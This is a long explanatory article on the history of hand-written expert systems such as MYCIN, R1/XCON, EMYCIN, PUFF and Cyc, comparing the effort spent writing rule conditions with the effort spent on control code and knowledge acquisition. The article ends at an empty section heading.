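# Expert systems and hand-written rules: is the hard part writing the conditions or the control code?

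## What are the conditions and what is the control code in a rule-based system?

A rule-based system is a computer program that expresses much of its behaviour as IF-THEN statements, called rules, rather than as ordinary step-by-step code. Each test in the IF part of a rule is a condition, and when all the conditions hold, the program may take the action in the THEN part. The control code is a separate piece of software that finds which rules apply and chooses which one to carry out. The design became prominent in the 1970s with expert systems, programs meant to give specialist-level advice in a narrow field, such as blood infections or the structure of organic molecules.

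Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) gave what became the standard answer to the question of which part of a rule-based system takes the most work to build. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University had produced several of the early expert systems, and in its experience the control code could stay simple, while the knowledge in the rules was scarce and slow to collect. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as a condition and what counts as control, so it helps to look at a real rule first.

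### One rule, taken apart

MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN team's history of the project, divides such a program into two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. MYCIN's knowledge base consists mostly of rules, of which there were 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. "Inference engine" is the expert-system term for control code.

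A later chapter of that history, *Knowledge Engineering*, reprints a session from 1974 in which a knowledge engineer, the person who puts an expert's knowledge into a form the program can use, entered a new rule. The engineer typed four clauses in rough English. The organism was a gram-negative rod, it was anaerobic, it came from the blood, and "you think" it entered through the gut. The conclusion was that it was probably a *Bacteroides*, a kind of gut bacterium, and the engineer put the certainty at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN translated the clauses into its internal code and printed its reading back for approval. In compact form the result was:

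```
IF    site of the culture       = blood
  and stain of the organism     = gram-negative
  and shape of the organism     = rod
  and aerobicity                = anaerobic
  and portal of entry           = gastrointestinal tract
THEN  identity of the organism  = Bacteroides   (certainty 0.9)
```

The four clauses have become five conditions because "gram-negative rod" describes two facts, the colour the cell takes under a standard laboratory stain and the cell's shape. The program stores these facts separately, so it has to test them separately.

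Each condition refers to a property, such as the stain or the portal of entry. This property is a predicate whose value somebody has to measure or compute before any rule can use it. MYCIN's builders called these properties "clinical parameters" and used "predicate" for the function that does the comparing. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe counts 65 clinical parameters in the 1975 program. Each had its own record, which could hold its possible values, the question to ask the physician, and a list of the rules that could supply its value. Writing a condition can therefore involve creating a property as well as choosing the test that refers to it. EMYCIN, a later version of the program without the medical rules, had an editor that checked for this. If a new rule mentioned an unfamiliar property, and correcting the spelling did not help, the editor stopped and prompted the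 builder to describe the property.

The properties also differ in where their values come from. A laboratory can report the stain, but the physician has to judge the portal of entry, as the engineer acknowledges with the words "you think".

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN attaches certainty factors to facts as well as rules, on a scale from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (known to be true). Suppose the physician is sure of the site, the stain and the aerobicity, but gives 0.8 for the rod shape and 0.6 for entry through the gut. MYCIN takes the lowest value, 0.6, as its confidence in the whole IF part and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.9 to get 0.54 for *Bacteroides*. It treats a condition at 0.2 or below as false, and Shortliffe says the builders chose this threshold empirically. If a second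 rule independently supports the same organism, MYCIN combines the two positive certainties *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so agreeing evidence raises the certainty but never above 1.

A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so an expert who thinks "A or B or C suggests D" can end up with three rules. The number of rules can therefore be a misleading measure of a system.

### The control loop

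The control code in its simplest form is short. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe it as a loop that selects a rule and executes it, then starts again with the changed facts. In pseudocode:

```
facts = everything known about the case
repeat:
    satisfied = empty list
    for each rule in the rule base:
        if all its conditions hold in facts
           and it has not already acted on these same facts:
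            add the rule to satisfied
    if satisfied is empty: stop
    chosen = the rule in satisfied with the most conditions
    carry out the action of chosen, updating facts
```

The line that picks `chosen` does the conflict resolution, which means choosing among several rules whose conditions all hold. Davis and King list five methods in use by the mid-1970s. A program can choose the rule highest in a fixed list, the rule that matches the most important data, the most specific rule, the rule that takes precedence in a separate table, or the rule related to the most recent events.

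Preferring the more specific rule is the method that most resembles ordinary reasoning about exceptions. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a report on a program that configured computer orders, defines this preference exactly. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches and some further facts, the control code picks the rule that matches more, on the assumption that its author wrote it for the special situation at hand. The pseudocode approximates this by counting conditions. The test for whether a rule has already acted prevents loops, because a rule whose conditions stay true would otherwise fire for ever, according to *Conflict Resolution*, a University of Texas page on the rule language OPS5.

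### Three rules run by hand

Three small rules illustrate all of this. The drugs come from a 1970s MYCIN rule, but the allergy was added for the example.

- Rule A: IF the stain is gram-negative, and the shape is rod, and the organism is anaerobic, THEN the organism is *Bacteroides*.
- Rule B: IF the organism is *Bacteroides*, and no drug is chosen yet, THEN choose clindamycin.
- Rule C: IF the organism is *Bacteroides*, and the patient is allergic to clindamycin, and no drug is chosen yet, THEN choose chloramphenicol.

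The starting facts are a gram-negative stain, a rod shape, anaerobic growth and an allergy to clindamycin. Certainty factors are left out.

| Cycle | Satisfied rules | Rule that acts | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | organism is *Bacteroides* |
| 2 | B, C | C (three conditions against two) | drug is chloramphenicol |
| 3 | none | none; the loop stops | |

In the first cycle, the conditions of B and C both fail because the organism has not yet been identified. Rule A identifies it, so the conditions of both B and C are true in the second cycle. The system chooses C because it is the more specific rule, and the patient gets the safe drug.

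The condition "no drug is chosen yet" expresses no medical knowledge and is there only to steer the loop. Without it, rule B's conditions would still be true in the third cycle, and because the rule would not yet have acted, it would add clindamycin to the prescription of a patient who is allergic to it. Davis and King describe symbols that programmers add to the facts for this purpose, to keep a rule from firing again later. They list the need for such symbols among the reasons rule-based programs are hard to read.

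Knowledge can also move from the control code into the rules. If the control code took the first satisfied rule in the list, it would choose B over C in the second cycle. The author could fix that by moving C above B, or by adding a condition to B, "the patient is not allergic to clindamycin", and then another for every later exception. The same piece of medical knowledge can therefore sit in a condition, in the order of the rules or in the method of conflict resolution, so a count of hours spent "on the conditions" depends on where the builders happened to put it.

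*Knowledge Engineering* reports that an expert writing rules for MYCIN sometimes had to understand how the control code would use a rule and how the rule would affect the overall solution. MYCIN's builders had expected that experts could write rules without learning this.

### Forward and backward chaining

The hand run used forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. The data satisfy the conditions of one rule, its action satisfies the conditions of another, and so on until no more rules apply. Forward chaining suits tasks in which the facts are present at the start and the program has to build something from them.

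Backward chaining starts from the question. With the same three rules, the program would start with "which drug?" and find that the actions of rules B and C answer it. Both rules depend on the organism's identity, which is unknown, so the program next looks for a rule that identifies the organism and finds only rule A. Rule A depends on the stain, shape and aerobicity. No rule supplies those, so the program prompts the physician for them. If the stain is gram-positive, rule A cannot apply, so the program does not need the shape.

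MYCIN works mainly in this way, using two procedures that call each other. One checks the conditions of a rule, and the other finds any missing values. According to Shortliffe, the program first asks the physician for laboratory facts and turns to its rules only if the physician does not know them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. The order of conditions within a rule also partly controls which questions the program asks, because once a condition fails, the program skips any questions that later conditions would have required.

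MYCIN also departs from the simple loop by generally running all the applicable rules instead of choosing one. Davis and King argue that in a field where the evidence is a matter of judgement and every possibility should be considered, it is better to run them all and let their certainty factors add up, regardless of how specific each rule is. "The control code" can therefore mean any of several designs, and the builder has to decide which one suits the task.

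### The claim that the knowledge is the bottleneck

The loop doesn't mention bacteria, so someone can replace the medical rules with rules about another subject and run the same code. A system with its rules removed is called a shell, and EMYCIN was one. Feigenbaum's opening example is PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders from breathing tests. The engineers took a version of MYCIN without its infection rules and wrote 55 new ones, working from 100 cases with a lung specialist. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with the expert's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely severity had to match.

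Feigenbaum hypothesized from cases like this that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality or strength of its inference method. He argued that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor", and that "the interesting action arises from the knowledge base, not the inference engine." He therefore considered knowledge acquisition, the work of getting what an expert knows into the program, "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems.

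The most striking evidence in the paper comes from DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings. On one compound, its knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added a simple theory for interpreting a second instrument's data, only the correct structure remained. However, the second instrument provided new measurements as well as new knowledge. DENDRAL also had a strong method, built around a combinatorial algorithm mathematically proven to generate every legal structure without repeats. The example therefore supports the view that knowledge makes the difference once a good enough method is in place, but not the stronger claim that the method hardly matters.

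In a 1980 account of its work, the Stanford Heuristic Programming Project, Feigenbaum's own laboratory, argued that if an expert system's power is primarily a function of the quality and completeness of its knowledge base, then acquiring that knowledge is the critical problem. This follows only if knowledge is also hard to acquire and adequate control code is easy to come by, since the most important part of a system need not be the hardest to obtain. The same account lists among its open research questions how a control structure can be simple enough to understand and still sophisticated enough for high performance.

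Feigenbaum's "knowledge" also covers more than conditions. It includes chemical models, tables of data and rules, and a rule has an action and a certainty factor that somebody must get right. Saying that the *conditions* are the hard part narrows Feigenbaum's claim, and the narrower version can mean at least three things.

The claim that conditions are the hard part may mean that finding, wording and tuning them takes most of the hours needed to build the first working system. The evidence from MYCIN's history is mixed. Its rules grew through a cycle in which the expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases, the two discussed any problems, and the expert then tried new cases until more problems appeared. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the slowness of that cycle one of the key problems in building an expert system. It also says that much of the time, particularly in the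 early years, was spent outside the cycle, changing the code so that the program would run efficiently, or run at all, with new kinds of knowledge.

The claim may instead be about upkeep. The engineer reran old cases because a new rule can spoil an answer that used to be right, and that risk continues after the system goes into service. A rule base might be easy to write but hard to keep correct, in which case we could learn little about the total effort from a record of the first few months, like PUFF's.

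The most radical view is that some conditions cannot be written down at all, so for some tasks no amount of interviewing will produce an adequate rule base. Feigenbaum thought writing conditions was laborious but possible. The expert, in his words, "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he believed that painstaking analysis of many specific problems could bring out this private knowledge.

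In a learned system, people supply examples or rewards instead of writing the conditions, weights or actions themselves. A fitting procedure then adjusts the program until its outputs match the examples or earn more reward. Feigenbaum's group was already trying this in the 1970s with Meta-DENDRAL, which used the recorded spectra of known compounds to infer rules about how molecules break apart. These rules had the same form as the ones chemists had supplied by hand.

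## Where did the work go in the systems whose history was recorded?

The best-documented history is that of R1, a program that configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, which later renamed it XCON. Digital let customers choose their own components, so most orders were unique. Somebody had to check that the 90 or so parts of a typical system would work together, add any that were missing and decide where each one went in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programming and failed.

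### R1's first year

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, dates its start to December 1978. A prototype with about 250 rules took about three person-months and could configure simple orders. Those three person-months don't include two pieces of work that other people had already done. The control code came with OPS, a rule language that McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University had and wanted to try on a serious task. Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had divided the job into subtasks and described what each one required.

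The builder of a program that handles the simple cases still has little idea how many more rules it will need. In the spring of 1979 McDermott guessed from R1's mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the true share had been nearer a third. The first 250 rules covered the basic task, and the other 500 dealt with special situations. McDermott was surprised that the special situations needed twice as much knowledge, since the prototype could already configure systems correctly.

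The rules also needed facts to refer to. R1 had to have eight to ten pieces of information about each of 420 components, and the prototype's database described fewer than 100. Digital had no single source for the information, and much of it existed only on paper or in other forms computers couldn't read. Collecting it took about three person-months, as long as building the prototype. One of R1's rules checks whether a backplane, the board that modules plug into, has enough free slots for the next module. That condition is easy to write, but the program can't test it until somebody has found out how many slots each module takes.

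The control code turned out to be simpler than McDermott had planned. He had intended some rules to propose the next step and others to check it, reject bad steps and put R1 back on track. R1 needed only a plain control loop without the checking, because it could place the components in an order that never required undoing an earlier placement, provided it had enough knowledge at each step to choose the next one.

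McDermott thought R1's first task had been a lucky one. Digital's PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components as the computers R1 started with, and their constraints were less specific. If the project had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. R1 therefore shows that control can be easy when a task has the right structure, but McDermott did not assume that other tasks would have it.

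In October and November 1979 Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and all but two concerned details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others, or about 58 hours in total. If all six sat through every session, the checking took about 350 person-hours, or roughly two person-months, which is nearly as long as it took to write the prototype. By then the whole project had used a little less than one person-year.

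### R1 in service

From May to December 1980, staff at Digital's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders that R1 processed. Many people at Digital were disturbed, because after the test they had expected it to configure at least 90 per cent correctly. An engineer sorted the reports into five causes, which occurred about equally often:

- a wrong component description in the database
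- incorrect configuration knowledge
- missing configuration knowledge
- an error in the order as somebody had entered it
- a misunderstanding by the person filing the report.

Faulty or missing rules therefore accounted for about two in five reports, or 16 per cent of all orders, and bad component data for another 8 per cent. No category covers faults in the control code. This suggests that OPS caused little trouble, although an engineer might well have classed a rule that acted at the wrong moment as incorrect knowledge. McDermott attributed the poor results to inexperience. R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its knowledge was still very incomplete.

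R1 had about 500 rules in June 1980, after a rewrite removed redundant ones, and about 850 in December. Only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. The rest gave R1 new abilities. About 100 handled customers' special requirements, another 100 planned the floor layout of the cabinets, and about 50 dealt with incomplete orders.

The rules for incomplete orders came from a misunderstanding about the job. Adding missing components was one of the main reasons for building R1, but in July a plant manager complained that it did so. The plants preferred to assemble whatever they could from an incomplete order while they asked the customer about the rest. In less than a person-month, McDermott and two colleagues at Digital changed R1 to configure such orders a second time without the affected parts. The conditions were not hard to write once somebody had mentioned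 what the plants wanted.

The control code also took work in 1980, because R1 was too slow. At the end of the 1979 test, an average order needed about 2.5 minutes of processor time. After R1 moved to a slower machine the following August, an average order needed about 15 minutes. By then orders had also become more complex, and R1 was running a fifth of them twice. Digital wanted less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, the principal designer of OPS, began rewriting the OPS interpreter in a faster language early in 1980, and its rule compiler was still unfinished when McDermott wrote the history. There is no total for the hours, but work spread over more than a year could be substantial compared with the one person-year that produced the first usable R1.

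Digital meanwhile set up a group of 12 to take over the program. Five maintained and extended the rules, three collected component data, three worked on getting information to and from the departments that used R1, and one managed the group. By McDermott's account, most of the whole effort had nothing directly to do with AI and went into helping more and more people understand why this kind of program suited the task and why they had to think about it differently from ordinary software.

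*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, reports that the new group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain XCON alone. The program had about 1,000 rules at that point and later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, put XCON at about 3,500 rules and the effort since the first version at more than 50 person-years. Even if all of the first person-year went into the first 750 rules, they took about two and a half working hours each. Each rule added afterwards took more than four working days. The comparison is rough, because the later figure covers all the development work, including changes to existing rules. Still, a count that ended in 1979 would have included less than a fiftieth of the eventual labour.

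Roughly half of the rules added to XCON helped it do its original job better. Somewhat less than 40 per cent of the added rules made major refinements to its knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor ones. The rest gave XCON more to do, with about 35 per cent covering new types of computer and 15 per cent extending the task, for example to laying out cables.

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Those 3,100 or so rules were four times the entire rule base of 1979. Digital kept changing its products, so many of the rules would have needed changing even if they had all been right when written. XCON was also getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language. XCON's history supports the claim that conditions are the hard part much more strongly for upkeep than for the first working system, which one researcher and a few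 engineers built in under a year.

### The same control code with new rules

Shells offer something close to a natural experiment, because anyone who used the shell EMYCIN started with working control code and spent most of their time on the new subject. Bennett and Engelmore (1981) recorded the effort for two systems built with it in *Experience Using EMYCIN*.

SACON advised engineers on how to set up a large program that simulated the behaviour of structures such as aircraft wings. Learning to use all of that program's options well took about a year. SACON had 170 rules, which referred to about 140 properties. Its expert spent about two person-months explaining the task and formulating the knowledge, and implementing and testing the rules took about two more. That averages four hours a rule, not counting meetings, problem formulation, demonstrations or report writing. The control code hardly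 changed. EMYCIN's medical origins showed in a few places, mainly in the wording of its questions and advice, but none of the facilities the builders used needed significant reprogramming.

CLOT, which identified bleeding disorders, was built much faster. Its 63 rules took three days and about 60 person-hours, or roughly an hour per rule. However, the knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined it. The EMYCIN shell had also improved since SACON, and now checked more of what the builders typed, filled in default values and accepted abbreviated rules. Earlier programming work on the shell therefore saved some of the time on CLOT's rules, and the figure of an hour per rule doesn't include that work.

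Bennett and Engelmore also describe a third kind of work, which is planning what they call the inference structure, the chain of intermediate conclusions between the data and the advice. The builders had to settle this before writing many rules. SACON works from the load on each part of a structure to a numerical estimate of stress, then to a named behaviour such as metal fatigue, then to the worst case for the whole structure, and finally to a recommended analysis. Without such a plan, they found, interviews with an expert typically produced "a confused and unusable web of facts". The plan determines which properties the conditions can mention, but it is not itself a condition, nor is it part of the control code, since EMYCIN ran the same code for SACON and CLOT.

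Feigenbaum's figure of less than 50 hours for PUFF, the lung program, leaves out the engineers' time and covers only the first 55 rules. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, count 64 rules in the EMYCIN version and 400 in the version the hospital used every day, but they do not record how long the extra rules took. Part of the increase may come from a different way of counting, since a single EMYCIN rule could contain alternatives joined by "or".

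The team tried PUFF's rules on 107 cases and revised them until its expert was satisfied, then froze the program and tested it on 144 new cases. PUFF agreed with the expert on 96 per cent of diagnoses, to within one degree of severity, and with a physician from another medical centre on 89 per cent. The two physicians agreed with each other on 92 per cent.

The team wrote the hospital version without EMYCIN, which ran on a research computer at Stanford and was impractical for routine work at a hospital in San Francisco. Instead, they translated the rules into ordinary procedures in the programming language BASIC. Aikins and colleagues say this was feasible because EMYCIN's reasoning was simple. The translation is better evidence for Feigenbaum's view than the reuse of the shell, because the knowledge remained useful without EMYCIN's control code. However, the two versions became incompatible,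 and a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other.

All three systems resemble MYCIN, though. They take data about a single case and select from conclusions that their builders listed in advance, such as SACON's 36 types of analysis or CLOT's 13 diagnoses. PUFF's builders also chose their problem partly because it was small and the hospital already had the data in a computer. The shells show that reusing control code on a task of the same kind takes almost no work, but not how many tasks are of that kind or how much work it took to write the code.

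### The early years of MYCIN

EMYCIN's control code came from MYCIN, whose builders had spent much of their early time changing that code to handle new kinds of knowledge. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that they also spent a lot of time trying to understand how the experts saw diagnosis and therapy as a whole, and some time rethinking the program's general approach. Keeping the medical knowledge separate from the rest of the program made it easier to add new knowledge, but less so than they had hoped.

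The builders also wrote a good deal of supporting software, including a library of old cases, a system that reran many cases overnight and recorded how the advice had changed, and TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert trace a wrong answer to the rules behind it. This software was meant to make writing rules faster, but it was neither rules nor control code. The builders did not report hours for any of these activities, so "much" of the early time cannot be turned into a percentage.

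An example from DENDRAL, the group's earlier chemistry program, helps explain why MYCIN's early years look so different from the quick projects that followed. DENDRAL's first version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function called WEIGHT, which returned 12 for the letter C. Whenever the program met an element or isotope that the function did not cover, somebody had to edit the code. After the programmers moved such facts into a table, adding another was trivial, and only a new kind of knowledge required programming. MYCIN's builders kept meeting new kinds, while EMYCIN's users mostly added items of kinds that MYCIN could already handle. The two groups could therefore disagree about where the work lies even though both described their experience accurately.

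### The parts that are neither rules nor control

Bobrow and colleagues studied R1 alongside two systems in which a large share of the work went into something other than conditions or control code. One was the Dipmeter Advisor, which the oil-services company Schlumberger built to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers around an oil well. Its user interface took up 42 per cent of the program's memory, its knowledge base 22 per cent and its control code about 8 per cent. Another 13 per cent went to feature detection, the code that computes predicates for the rules by finding patterns in the instrument readings. Together, the knowledge base and feature detection took up more than four times as much memory as the control code.

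Memory use is a poor measure of labour, since a short algorithm can take longer to get right than a long description of a screen. The interface was still clearly a major job, and in other systems the three researchers knew, it made up a third to a half of the code. The Dipmeter Advisor's first version was also too slow and unwieldy to be useful, and Schlumberger reimplemented it on a different machine.

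Pride, from Xerox, helped engineers design the rollers and belts that move paper through a copier. Its builders wrote more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before they wrote any code. The knowledge was spread among engineers who specialized in different technologies or different parts of the design. The project began in early 1984 and had a prototype ready for testing about a year later.

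But Pride also needed more elaborate control than R1. One of its constraints required an idler roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drives the paper. If a design broke this constraint, Pride could try a wider idler or a narrower driver, but either change might violate another constraint. It had to track which decisions depended on which, and it relied on the engineer if its stored advice did not lead to an acceptable design. R1 did not need this kind of search because it never had to undo a placement. Bobrow and colleagues do not report how much of Pride's development time went into the design knowledge and how much went into the code for exploring alternatives.

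### Cyc

The largest attempt to write knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge, the program could learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Lenat repeatedly predicted rapid learning, but it had not happened by 2025.

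These totals work out to about 15,000 assertions per person-year, compared with fewer than 1,000 rules in R1's first year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an assertion can be a single plain fact, while a typical R1 rule combined several conditions. Still, Cyc shows that people can enter knowledge on an enormous scale with 40 years of funding.

Cyc's control code grew too. General logical inference was too slow over so many assertions, so Cyc's builders added special-purpose reasoners, each a faster method for one kind of question, and eventually had more than a thousand of them. The total of 2,000 person-years does not separate this work from entering knowledge. Cyc is an extreme case of labour spent on knowledge, but it is also evidence against the idea that one small piece of control code is enough for a knowledge base of any size.

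The table collects the recorded effort. A dash means that the accounts described above contain no figure.

| System | Rules | Effort on rules | Effort on control code |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 prototype, April 1979 | 250 | about 3 person-months | — (OPS already existed) |
| R1 at validation, late 1979 | 750 | under 1 person-year for the whole project | — |
| XCON, 1986 | 3,500 | over 50 further person-years for all development | — (rewritten for speed from 1980) |
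| XCON, 1987 | 6,200, about half changing each year | — | — |
| MYCIN, 1978 | almost 500 | — | "much" of the early time, no hours |
| EMYCIN | none | none | — |
| SACON | 170 | about 4 person-months | no significant reprogramming |
| CLOT | 63 | about 60 person-hours | no significant reprogramming |
| PUFF, first version | 55 | under 50 hours of the specialist's time | — (EMYCIN reused) |
| PUFF, hospital version | 400 | — | — (translated into BASIC) |
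| Dipmeter Advisor | — | — | — |
| Pride | — | — | — |
| Cyc | 30 million assertions | part of about 2,000 person-years | part of the same total |

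## Why is it hard to get conditions out of an expert?

Rules took so long to write partly because of the repeated proposing, testing and correcting through which MYCIN's rules were developed. *Knowledge Engineering* divides this process into six steps. The engineer can enter the changes and rerun old cases alone, but the other four steps need the expert's time. Whenever an old or new case reveals a fault, the engineer and expert return to the first step, and they stop only when a substantial number of new cases cause no problems.

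A faulty condition can also survive many rounds of testing and revision. When the builders counted how often each rule succeeded, they found that MYCIN had tried some rules many times without all their conditions ever holding. Some of these rules covered rare circumstances, and the builders kept them because much of an expert's skill lies in such rules. Others were too narrow, perhaps because someone had miscopied a condition. A few rules succeeded every time MYCIN tried them, occasionally in cases where they should have failed.

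Experts had particular trouble with certainty factors. Some wanted to see similar rules before choosing a number, so they could rate the new evidence as stronger than the evidence in one rule and weaker than that in another.

The loop starts only after the expert and the engineer have agreed on what the rules will be about, which *Knowledge Engineering* describes as the most difficult part. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words that experts use with a newcomer are probably too coarse for a program that has to perform at their level. For example, a physician can say "a sterile site" and expect a colleague to understand, but MYCIN can't test that condition until somebody has listed the sites that are normally sterile. Once the expert and the engineer have named the main concepts and worked out how they are related, the rules follow fairly quickly.

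### What R1's experts left out

R1's history suggests that experts also find it hard to tell how much they have left out. McDermott extended the program by giving it orders, showing the results to configuration experts and discussing anything they thought was wrong. In each discussion, they established when R1's action was inappropriate and what it should do instead. One mistake often led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. McDermott concluded that the experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when R1's mistakes showed them what was missing.

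The experts also "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had described everything relevant to two of the subtasks, so McDermott wrote those subtasks as ordinary procedures instead of rules. When the team rewrote R1 in 1980, it replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

When the experts discussed R1's mistakes, they could state what they knew once an example had reminded them of it. They had more trouble recalling their knowledge than putting it into words. This helps to explain why so many problem reports came in when the assembly plants began to use R1.

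### Interviews, thinking aloud and grids

In an interview, the expert has to recall and explain decisions away from the work, which R1's experts did badly. Thinking aloud avoids some of this problem. The expert says what comes to mind while working through a real case, which makes it easier to remember, but talking and working at the same time is an added demand. Both methods are still in use. *Expert Mind* (2026), for example, describes a system for the energy sector that combines them and stores the results for later retrieval. Nicholson (1992) points out in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems* that both methods also tend to produce a great deal of text. The engineer still has to find the conditions in it.

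The repertory grid, a technique from psychology, produces less text and more material that can go straight into a rule base. The expert lists some cases, then looks at three at a time and names a property that two share and the third lacks. The expert then names the property's opposite and rates every case on a scale between the two.

A small grid shows how this works. The patients come from a set of 24 contact-lens cases in Gaines and Shaw's *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*, but the order of the comparisons is invented. Each property here has only two values, so the table uses words instead of ratings.

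| Property | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Patient D | Patient E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear production | normal | normal | reduced | normal | normal |
| Astigmatism | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sight | short | short | short | long | long |
| Age group | young | young | young | young | older |
| **Lens prescribed** | soft | hard | none | soft | none |

The expert starts with patients A, B and C, and says that A and B produce enough tears while C does not. The expert then compares A, B and D and mentions astigmatism, which B has and the other two don't. These two properties explain the first four prescriptions. Patients with reduced tears get no lens, astigmatic patients with enough tears get a hard lens, and the rest get a soft one.

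Patient E matches patient B on both properties but gets no lens, so the expert has to find another difference and adds age and long sight. The expert can't tell from five patients which of the two matters. The full set of 24 shows that both are needed to rule out a lens, because young long-sighted patients who are otherwise like E get hard lenses, and so do older short-sighted ones.

An expert therefore has to explain less when filling in a grid than in an interview, but the cases must be well chosen. An expert who never thought of a patient like E would have no reason to mention age. Gaines and Shaw argue that experts can often supply a complete set of critical cases, which is why a program can derive usable rules from so few. They also warn that experts sometimes enter wrong cases or leave out properties, and R1's experts are a reason to take that seriously.

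By 1989 there were at least 65 software tools for knowledge acquisition, but Nicholson found little evidence to guide a choice among them. Nicholson ran a controlled experiment on two methods. Volunteers used the same program to record their own knowledge of a subject, once with a repertory grid and once by listing the possible classes and describing example cases in whatever groupings seemed natural. Nicholson then tested the rule bases from both methods on cases that the volunteers had classified themselves.

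Describing cases and comparing them in threes with the grid produced equally accurate rule bases, but the grid took more effort at two stages of the process. Nicholson seems to have recruited at least some of the volunteers from a master's course, so the result may not hold for specialists with decades of practice.

### Asking about a mistake

Experts remember more when they see an error, as McDermott noticed, and TEIRESIAS, the debugging program for MYCIN, made use of this. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) contrasts two ways of questioning a physician. The question "What should I know about the patient?" is too broad to answer easily. A physician can much more easily look at a case the program got wrong, along with all the facts and rules it used, and say what knowledge the program lacks.

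In the session that Davis reprints, MYCIN had wrongly named *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of an infection and missed two other bacteria. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible. One of its conditions was that the organism's general category was unknown, and the expert said MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. TEIRESIAS then listed the two rules that could have done so and marked the condition that had blocked each one. The expert judged both rules to be correct, so a rule was missing, and TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would identify the category in this patient.

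The expert typed two conditions, one about the type of infection and one about the sterile site. TEIRESIAS misread them as four, and the expert corrected it. The program had also compiled statistics on which properties usually appear together in MYCIN's rules, and it used them to suggest another condition, about the portal of entry, which the expert accepted. When TEIRESIAS reran the case with the new rule, all three errors were gone.

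This was easier than real work because Davis had created the errors by deleting an existing rule, and so knew that a single rule could repair them. The new rule is also logged under Davis's name, so the "expert" was the person who had built TEIRESIAS. Davis acknowledges that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of a project, when only a few rules are missing. TEIRESIAS needs an existing rule base, so it cannot help with the first framing. The expert must also understand backward chaining well enough to follow the program's reasoning. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used the complete TEIRESIAS system.

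### Can experts say what they know?

All these remedies assume that experts can state their conditions if somebody asks in the right way. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt this in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is the usual name for what people can use but cannot fully put into words. If an expert's conditions are tacit, a better interview won't bring them out.

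Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, applies this to the history of AI. Cheng regards the failure of expert systems as a large-scale engineering test that proved Polanyi right, and credits the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with the phrase "Polanyi's Revenge" for that failure. Cheng argues that the valuable part of expertise cannot be put into rules at all.

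Cheng argues that no set of readable rules could describe everything a large language model does. These models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If such a set of rules existed, it would amount to an expert system, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that whatever makes the models better must be something that rules cannot capture. But this history shows only that the expert systems people managed to write were weaker, not that every possible set of rules would be, including sets too large for anyone to write.

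Cheng also argues that separate IF-THEN statements, however many there are, cannot represent how the variables in a skill depend continuously on one another. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly but cannot explain how. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke.

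But a condition can refer to a quantity calculated from many variables, as SACON's rules did with estimated stress. Cheng also accepts that separate pieces can approximate a continuous whole ever more closely, as smaller tiles do in a mosaic. How good an approximation people can write probably depends on the task. Davis thought that questioning experts suited fields with distinct principles that people could specify, such as medical consultation, but not the parts of recognizing speech or scenes that rely on processing raw signals.

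### Extracting knowledge or building a model

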